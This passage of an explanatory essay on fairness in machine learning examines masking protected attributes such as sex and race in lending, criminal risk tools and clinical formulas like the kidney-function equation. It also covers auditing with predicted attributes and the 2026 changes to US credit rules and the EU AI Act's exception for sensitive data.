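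Some of the new favourable predictions were mistakes, as the higher false positive rate shows. Chen and colleagues count these as benefits too, because the person gets the outcome they want. That is debatable in lending. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) points out that a borrower who defaults faces fees, penalties and worse access to credit.

These experiments also didn't limit the number of favourable predictions, so one group could gain without the other losing, contrary to what "zero-sum" suggests. When Chen and colleagues applied another method, MirrorFair, only to the disadvantaged group, that group kept its gains and the advantaged group no longer lost anything. The overall rate of favourable predictions rose by 3.3 points instead of 2.3, and accuracy was about the same. However, SPD was significantly worse than with ordinary MirrorFair in half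 of the tasks, because the advantaged group kept its higher rate.

A bank could use FairMask in the same way by masking only women's sex. Anna would then get her loan without Carl losing his. But the bank would have to check each applicant's true sex to decide whom to mask. Every man would also keep a bonus that a woman could get only if the predictor classified her as a man.

Chen and colleagues contrast their results with levelling down, in which a method narrows a gap without helping the disadvantaged group. Earlier studies had found this in image and language tasks. One suggested explanation for the image results is that large models can satisfy a fairness constraint almost perfectly on their training data but do worse for everyone on new data. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the methods affected each group in much the same way on training data as on test data.

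Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, define levelling down more broadly, to include any loss for the advantaged group that isn't needed to help the disadvantaged one. In cancer screening, for example, a hospital could equalise detection rates by missing more cancers in the group it serves better. They argue that levelling down harms people arbitrarily and fails to show equal concern for those affected.

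By this definition, FairMask can level down even when women gain on average. If the number of loans isn't limited, refusing Carl a loan doesn't help any woman. The refusal can still be justified in lending because Carl had no right to six points for being a man, but the same reasoning wouldn't justify missing someone's cancer.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring minimum rates instead of equal ones. In the first set of invented loan applicants, the bank approved 80% of good male borrowers and 64% of good female borrowers. It could close this gap by approving 8 more good female borrowers or by refusing about 10 more good male borrowers. A minimum rate of 80% for each group would allow only the first option.

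### Women's risk of reoffending

In the bank's example, the points for being a man were an unfair bonus. But a protected attribute can also correct an error that a model would otherwise make, and replacing the attribute then brings the error back.

Corbett-Davies and Goel show this with COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10 without using their sex. In Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, and the difference was similar across the range of scores.

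A judge who detained everyone who scored 7 or higher would therefore detain some women who were no more dangerous than men she released. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that taking sex into account could reduce the number of people detained, especially women, with the same benefit to public safety.

Other tools raise the same concern. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research on a tool used for people under federal supervision after a conviction. The research found that the tool predicted arrests well for both sexes but tended to overestimate women's risk. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a British police tool may misjudge women's risk if its data doesn't capture how coercion and gender-based violence contribute to their offending.

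Wisconsin uses separate risk assessments for men and women. If a court there entered "male" for everyone, it would again overstate women's risk. FairMask would overstate risk this way only for women whose records resembled men's, perhaps because they had more previous convictions.

This complicates one of FairMask's best results, its reduction of the gap between men and women on Compas. The Compas dataset used in fairness research also comes from Broward County, and the favourable prediction is that someone won't reoffend. Since women there reoffend less, the original gap very probably favoured them. Researchers count the reduction as an improvement in fairness, but some of it may come from overstating women's risk or understating men's.

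### A direct test on kidney function

In 2021 the group behind the kidney formula compared the original with a masked version (leaving out the race term) and a retrained version (refitting the formula without race). They used data on 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, whose kidney function had also been measured more directly.

The table shows the median error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size. A healthy young adult typically has a value of about 100, and a value below 60 is one sign of chronic kidney disease.

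| Version of the formula | Black patients | Non-Black patients | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| Race term left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| Refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

Masking made the estimates worse for Black patients and left those for non-Black patients unchanged. Refitting halved the error for Black patients but made the estimates worse for everyone else. The difference between the groups' errors was the same with both methods. Varying the share of Black people in the data used for refitting moved error from one group to the other but didn't change the difference.

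The published formulas show what this means for a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.4 milligrams per decilitre (creatinine is the substance measured in the blood test):

| Version of the formula | If he is Black | If he isn't Black |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with race | 67 | 58 |
| Race term left out | 58 | 58 |
| Refitted without race | 61 | 61 |

Masking moves the Black man's estimate below 60, while refitting keeps it above 60 and moves the non-Black man's estimate above 60 too. In the US, leaving out the race term would raise the estimated share of Black adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 17.8%. Refitting would raise it to 16.3% and lower the share among other adults from 11.7% to 10.3%, or by about 3 million people.

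Whether a lower estimate harms a patient depends on what doctors do with it. It can lead to earlier diagnosis and treatment, but it can also lead to a false diagnosis or cause a doctor to withhold a drug that is unsafe for people with weak kidneys. An estimate that is too high carries the opposite risks.

Masking may cause larger errors in some settings. In one study from the meta-analysis *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, the formula without its race term underestimated Black patients' kidney function by an average of 12.3, though the confidence interval was wide (4.5 to 20.1).

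A US task force recommended the refitted formula. In Europe, according to *CYSTATIN C*, the federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 formula without separate values for Black patients, which amounts to masking, partly because European countries have few Black people. The 2009 formula is more accurate than the refitted one for non-Black patients, so this choice avoids making estimates worse for the majority but leaves Black patients with the error from masking.

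### Is race standing in for something else?

Critics of race terms argue that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for biology. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that in the data behind the 2009 formula, Black people had creatinine levels 15.9% higher than white people with the same measured kidney function. Some researchers suggested greater muscle mass as the reason. If so, a muscular white patient would also need the formula's race correction, and a slightly built Black patient might not.

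Evidence from other countries supports the critics. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* reports that removing race from the formulas improved estimates for Black adults in most studies. A correction based largely on Americans may not suit Black people elsewhere, which could explain why this finding seems to contradict the 2021 comparison.

A better measurement can make the race term less necessary. The 2021 researchers also refitted, without race, a formula that combined creatinine with cystatin C, another substance in the blood. Its estimates were 0.1 too low for Black patients and 2.9 too high for others. This gap of 3.0 between the groups was about the same as with the original creatinine formula, which did use race. Masking can't achieve this because it adds no new information about the patient.

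*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a 2025 review, describes similar successes. An older calculator rated Black and Hispanic women 15–18% less likely than white women to have a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. A 2021 version used clinical factors such as chronic high blood pressure instead of race and performed equally well. PREVENT, a model of heart disease risk, replaced race with biomarkers, medication history and measures of social deprivation, and predicted about as well as its predecessor.

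Such substitutes don't always exist. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* tested a model that helps decide how often women need screening. With race and ethnicity included, its predictions matched outcomes for each group. Without them, it predicted 61% as many advanced cancers as occurred among Black women and 128% as many among Asian women. Leaving them out also reduced the share of Black women with advanced cancer whom the model had placed at intermediate or high risk from 75.3% to 47.5%, so more of these women could miss out on the extra screening they needed.

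*Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) defends keeping race for a similar reason. In its data, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of white patients had a cardiovascular event within three years. The researchers estimate that removing the race term would understate a typical Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points. The groups differ by about 15 points, so the other predictors seem to account for most of that gap.

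Including race can also make a model worse for Black patients. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, another 2026 study, compared models with and without race for emergency department patients. Adding race left overall accuracy at 76.75%, but the share of admitted patients the model identified fell from 53.5% to 43.2% among Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% among Hispanic patients.

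The outcomes being predicted may help explain the contrast with breast cancer. Advanced cancer is a disease, although its diagnosis depends partly on access to care, whereas hospital admission is a decision by staff. A model trained on past admissions can therefore learn any tendency to admit Black patients less readily than white patients with the same needs. The study doesn't show that this happened, but if it did, leaving out race could help the patients staff had overlooked, even if it made the model worse at predicting staff decisions.

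### Objections to accurate predictions

Someone can accept that an attribute makes predictions more accurate and still object to using it. Suppose a man and a woman have identical criminal records, and a risk tool that uses sex leads a court to detain him and release her. He could complain that the court is judging him by what other men have done. Corbett-Davies and Goel would reply that courts should treat people with similar risks alike, and that ignoring sex overstates the woman's risk because men with the same record pose a higher risk. The two sides disagree about whether people are alike when they have the same record or when they have the same risk.

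US law doesn't settle this completely. Courts are suspicious of government decisions that explicitly use race or sex, but sometimes allow them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of sex in risk assessment because it promoted accuracy. The defendant had argued that this use violated his right to due process, so the court didn't decide whether it violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

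*How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) finds a consensus that these tools shouldn't use race, but disagreement about sex. New Jersey, for example, prohibits pretrial recommendations that discriminate by gender, while some other rules list sex as a risk factor. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) concludes from an experiment with human participants that age and sex, but not race, should count when judging whether two defendants are similar.

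Accuracy alone can't justify treating sex and race differently, because race might also improve predictions of who will be arrested. Such an improvement would be suspect partly because Black and white people who commit the same offence often have different chances of arrest, particularly for minor offences such as drug use, as Corbett-Davies and Goel note. They suggest predicting violent offences instead, where researchers believe this problem is smaller. The same doubt applies to sex, because if police are quicker to arrest men, women's risk may look lower than it is.

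In a later version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that limiting the influence of protected attributes typically produces policies that are worse on every goal considered than some available alternative. A critic could accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion by arguing that not being judged by one's sex or race should be one of those goals.

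## Can an organisation stop collecting the attribute once it is masked?

Once a bank has trained its classifier, and FairMask's attribute predictor if it uses one, it can make decisions without knowing any new applicant's sex. If it stops recording sex, it can tell a rejected applicant that nobody involved in the decision knew hers, but it can no longer find out how its decisions affect women.

SPD, DI, EOD and AOD all compare groups, so calculating them requires knowing who belongs to which group. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, point out that this makes them hard to use when privacy law or people's reluctance to share the information keeps it out of the data. The bank can still calculate flip rate by changing entries in the sex column, but the rate is always zero when that column is masked. The bank also can't measure the strength of its proxies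 without collecting the attribute, because that requires comparing an attribute predictor's output with true values.

Proxies can also change over time. Suppose the bank's masked classifier approves 75% of applicants with long hours and 25% of those with short hours, whatever their sex. At first, 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women work long hours, so the bank approves 65 men and 45 women, and SPD is −0.20. A few years later, only 20 of 100 women work long hours, perhaps because local nurseries have closed. The bank still approves 65 men but only 35 women, and SPD is −0.30.

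Without records of sex, the bank would notice only that the share of applicants with long hours had fallen from 60% to 50%. The share would fall by the same amount if men went from half of the applicants to a quarter and nobody's habits changed.

### Auditing with guesses

Organisations that audit without collecting people's sex or race usually estimate it, and use the estimate only for the audit. American lenders often estimate race from surnames and addresses. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, changed its credit rules in 2026, some commenters asked it to confirm that lenders could still use such "proxy analysis", according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

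As with FairMask's synthetic groups, errors in the guesses can make a gap look smaller or larger than it is. For example, two banks might each have 100 male and 100 female applicants, with 80 of the men and 40 of the women working long hours. One bank discriminates directly, approving 60% of men and 40% of women whatever their hours. The other uses the masked classifier described above. Both have an SPD of −0.20.

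Now an auditor labels everyone with long hours a man and everyone else a woman. At the first bank, the 120 people labelled men include 40 women, and the bank approves 64 of the 120 (53%). It approves 36 of the 80 people labelled women (45%), so the auditor reports an SPD of −0.08. At the second bank, the approval rates for the two labels are 75% and 25%, and the auditor reports −0.50.

Errors in the auditor's guesses shrink the measured gap at the first bank because they are unrelated to its decisions. At the second bank, the auditor groups people by the same feature that decides their loans. This overlap is a particular risk with masked classifiers, because their decisions and the auditor's guesses both depend on people's other features.

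### A measured gap of zero

An audit that uses predicted attributes can also miss a real gap. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that a score can be statistically independent of the predicted attribute but still depend on the true one. They describe this result as folklore, but give their own counterexamples because they couldn't find a precise reference.

The first has two equally large groups, A and B, and one feature, X, which runs from 0 to 1. The predictor guesses whichever group is more likely given X. A correction then shifts the scores so that both predicted groups have the same distribution:

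| Value of X | Share of group A | Share of group B | Guess | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 80% | 0% | A | X + 0.3 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0% | 60% | B | X − 0.2 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20% | 40% | B | X − 0.2 |

Within each range, people are spread evenly. After the correction, the scores in both predicted groups are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8, so an auditor who used the guesses would find no difference. But 40% of the real group A and 60% of the real group B score below 0.55. If a bank approved everyone above that score, its approval rates for the two real groups would differ by 20 percentage points.

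Their second counterexample starts with a rule that uses people's true group to give both groups the same distribution of scores, with half of each group scoring above 0.625. When the rule uses the predicted group instead, the share above 0.625 stays at 50% in one group and falls to 25% in the other. So a model that achieves parity by using the true attribute can lose that parity when someone replaces the attribute with a prediction.

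### When guesses can give a usable answer

Other researchers have shown that, under certain assumptions, a small gap between predicted groups implies a small gap between true ones. Generali Lince and colleagues think these assumptions are often too strong in practice. Whether they hold depends partly on how the system makes its decisions, as the two banks show.

If the labelling errors are unrelated to the decisions among men and among women, the distortion follows a simple formula:

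measured SPD = true SPD × [P(man | labelled man) − P(man | labelled woman)]

In the example, the bracket is 80/120 − 20/80 ≈ 0.417. Dividing the first bank's measured gap by 0.417 gives the correct answer, −0.20. The same correction gives −1.20 for the second bank, which is impossible.

Probabilities work better for a masked classifier. An applicant with long hours has a 0.667 chance of being a man, and one with short hours has a 0.25 chance. The second bank approves 90 applicants with long hours and 20 with short hours, so the expected number of approved men is 90 × 0.667 + 20 × 0.25 = 65, which is correct. This works because sex has no further influence on the decision once the auditor accounts for every feature the classifier uses. It fails at the first bank, where sex still influences the decision after accounting for the other features.

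| Basis of the audit | SPD, direct discrimination | SPD, masked classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True sex | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Predicted sex | −0.08 | −0.50 |
| Predicted sex, corrected for errors | −0.20 | −1.20 |
| Probabilities | −0.03 | −0.20 |

For EOD, the probabilities would also have to reflect whether people repaid. And they must be accurate for the current applicants, so estimates from a predictor trained on artificially balanced records, like FairMask's, may not be suitable. In the earlier scenario, where the number of women working long hours fell, the old probabilities would give an SPD of −0.21 when the true value was −0.30.

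An auditor who trusts neither assumption can still calculate bounds. The second bank approves 90 of the 120 people labelled men. At least 50 of those approved must be men, because only 40 women were mislabelled. Applying the same reasoning to everyone puts SPD between −0.90 and +0.10, a range too wide to be useful. But suppose the predictor labelled 95% of each sex correctly, and the bank approved 65 of the 100 people labelled men and 45 of the 100 labelled women. SPD would then be between −0.30 and −0.10, so the auditor could be sure that women had the lower approval rate.

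All of these methods need error rates or probabilities, which have to come from people whose true sex is known. Guesses can therefore supplement a small sample of true values, but they can't replace it.

### Disparate impact in US law

Whether an organisation needs to know the gaps in results between groups depends partly on the law. In the United States, knowing them matters less for disparate treatment, which is about what a decision is based on, than for disparate impact, which is about unequal results without a legitimate justification. A disparate-impact claim usually starts with such a gap, and an organisation can't measure it without knowing who belongs to which group.

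The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims for employment in 1971 and for housing in 2015, but it has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows them. Regulation B, which implements that law, had supported them since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

The federal government has turned against disparate-impact claims. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate their use as far as possible. The CFPB's new version of Regulation B, in effect since 21 July 2026, states that the credit law doesn't recognise such claims. The CFPB argues that the law refers to discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, not to the effects of a practice. It also worries that lenders might start considering race or sex to avoid liability for unequal results. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped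 enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

The credit rule may not last. In October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). The title of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* indicates that this was the second such suit.

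Even if the rule survives, it doesn't change the Fair Housing Act or state laws, and commenters on both sides told the CFPB that lenders would still have to comply with them. A mortgage lender, for example, still has a legal reason to measure gaps between groups in its lending, although a federal agency is now less likely to bring a case.

### What American lenders may collect

For most consumer loans, American lenders are not allowed to ask about an applicant's race or sex. The bank in the running example, which records everyone's sex and trains its classifier on it, would therefore break this rule by collecting the data, even if it masked it later. Mortgages are the main exception, because lenders have to collect this information so that regulators can monitor them.

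Congress made another exception in 2010, for small-business lending. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires lenders to collect data on small businesses' credit applications, including the race, sex and ethnicity of the main owners. The regulator, the CFPB, has since narrowed this requirement, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). Lenders must comply with the revised rule from 1 January 2028.

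Section 1071 also bars the people who decide on a loan from seeing the owners' answers to these questions, where feasible. A bank can do the same with any masked attribute by storing the true values where auditors can use them but the decision system can't.

### Does a predicted attribute count as using it?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination on the basis of sex or race in "any aspect of a credit transaction". The ban itself doesn't specify whether this includes acting on a guess about an applicant's sex or race.

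There are good reasons to think it does. A loan officer who refused an applicant after guessing their race from a photograph couldn't defend himself by saying he had never seen an official record. Courts also accept indirect evidence of disparate treatment, such as a pattern of treating similar people outside the group better. Anna and Ruth, two of the bank's earlier applicants, both have 48 points for income and hours. FairMask labels only Anna a man, so only she gets the six extra points and the loan. The bank's intent wouldn't be hard to establish either, since it deliberately trained a model to detect sex and entered the result in the sex column. Even some supporters of the new CFPB rule said that intentionally using a proxy to discriminate would remain illegal.

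A defender of FairMask could reply that Ruth's sex made no difference, because a man with the same income and hours would also have been refused. The bank could make the same decisions without a sex column by giving the six extra points to everyone who works more than 40 hours. Many lenders have such cut-offs, and people don't normally describe them as using sex.

But a court might ask where the six points came from, and they are the bonus that the classifier learned to give men. FairMask's purpose of reducing bias should count in its favour, but it may not be enough. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), an employment case, the Supreme Court held that an explicitly sex-based policy doesn't become neutral just because the employer had no malicious motive.

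The stronger case seems to be that FairMask's prediction is a use of sex, because the classifier responds to the predicted label exactly as it would to a person's recorded sex. Entering the same value for everyone is easier to defend, since nobody gets a different score because of their actual or presumed sex. But the bank would still have used sex to train the classifier, and legal scholars disagree about whether using a protected attribute only in training can be disparate treatment.

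### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation on grounds such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination is lawful only under specific exceptions, and a victim doesn't have to prove intent. It therefore matters to a European bank whether using a predicted attribute counts as direct or indirect discrimination.

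The EU's Court of Justice considered a related question in *CHEZ* (2015). An electricity company in Bulgaria had installed meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, while customers elsewhere could easily read theirs. The Court held that a local shopkeeper could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination even if she wasn't Roma herself. It also said that the practice would be direct discrimination if the company had adopted it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most residents.

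*CHEZ* wasn't about algorithms, but it suggests that discrimination law can still apply to a decision based on a mistaken guess. Carl, whom FairMask labels a woman because he works short hours, might be able to complain of sex discrimination when he loses his loan.

### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

European organisations also need permission to hold some of the data that an audit uses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health. Sex and age aren't on the list, so the restriction mainly affects audits by ethnicity.

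The EU AI Act originally included an exception that let providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. High-risk systems include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. In July 2026 the EU extended the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that these organisations can also cause bias, and gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits. The change took effect on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

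The conditions are now in Article 4a of the AI Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists several. The processing must be strictly necessary, and synthetic or anonymised data must be insufficient for the purpose. The organisation must also limit re-use of the data, keep it secure and delete it once it has corrected the bias. EU data protection authorities had called for a narrow exception of this sort in January, the National Law Review reported.

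Article 4a allows these audits but doesn't itself require them. The AI Act does require providers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says many of the high-risk obligations have been postponed until 2027 and 2028. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* criticises the Act for not defining how a provider should show that it has done enough.

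The duty to delete the data makes it hard for a bank to keep a permanent record of every customer's ethnicity in case proxies change. The bank could instead ask a new sample of customers for their ethnicity each time it has reason to check for bias, and delete their answers afterwards.

FairMask may be harder to fit into the exception if it masks ethnicity. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information which indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation counts as sensitive data, so a predicted ethnicity may count too. The bank would then be processing sensitive data about every new applicant, and would have to explain why this was strictly necessary when it could enter the same value for everyone without predicting anyone's ethnicity.
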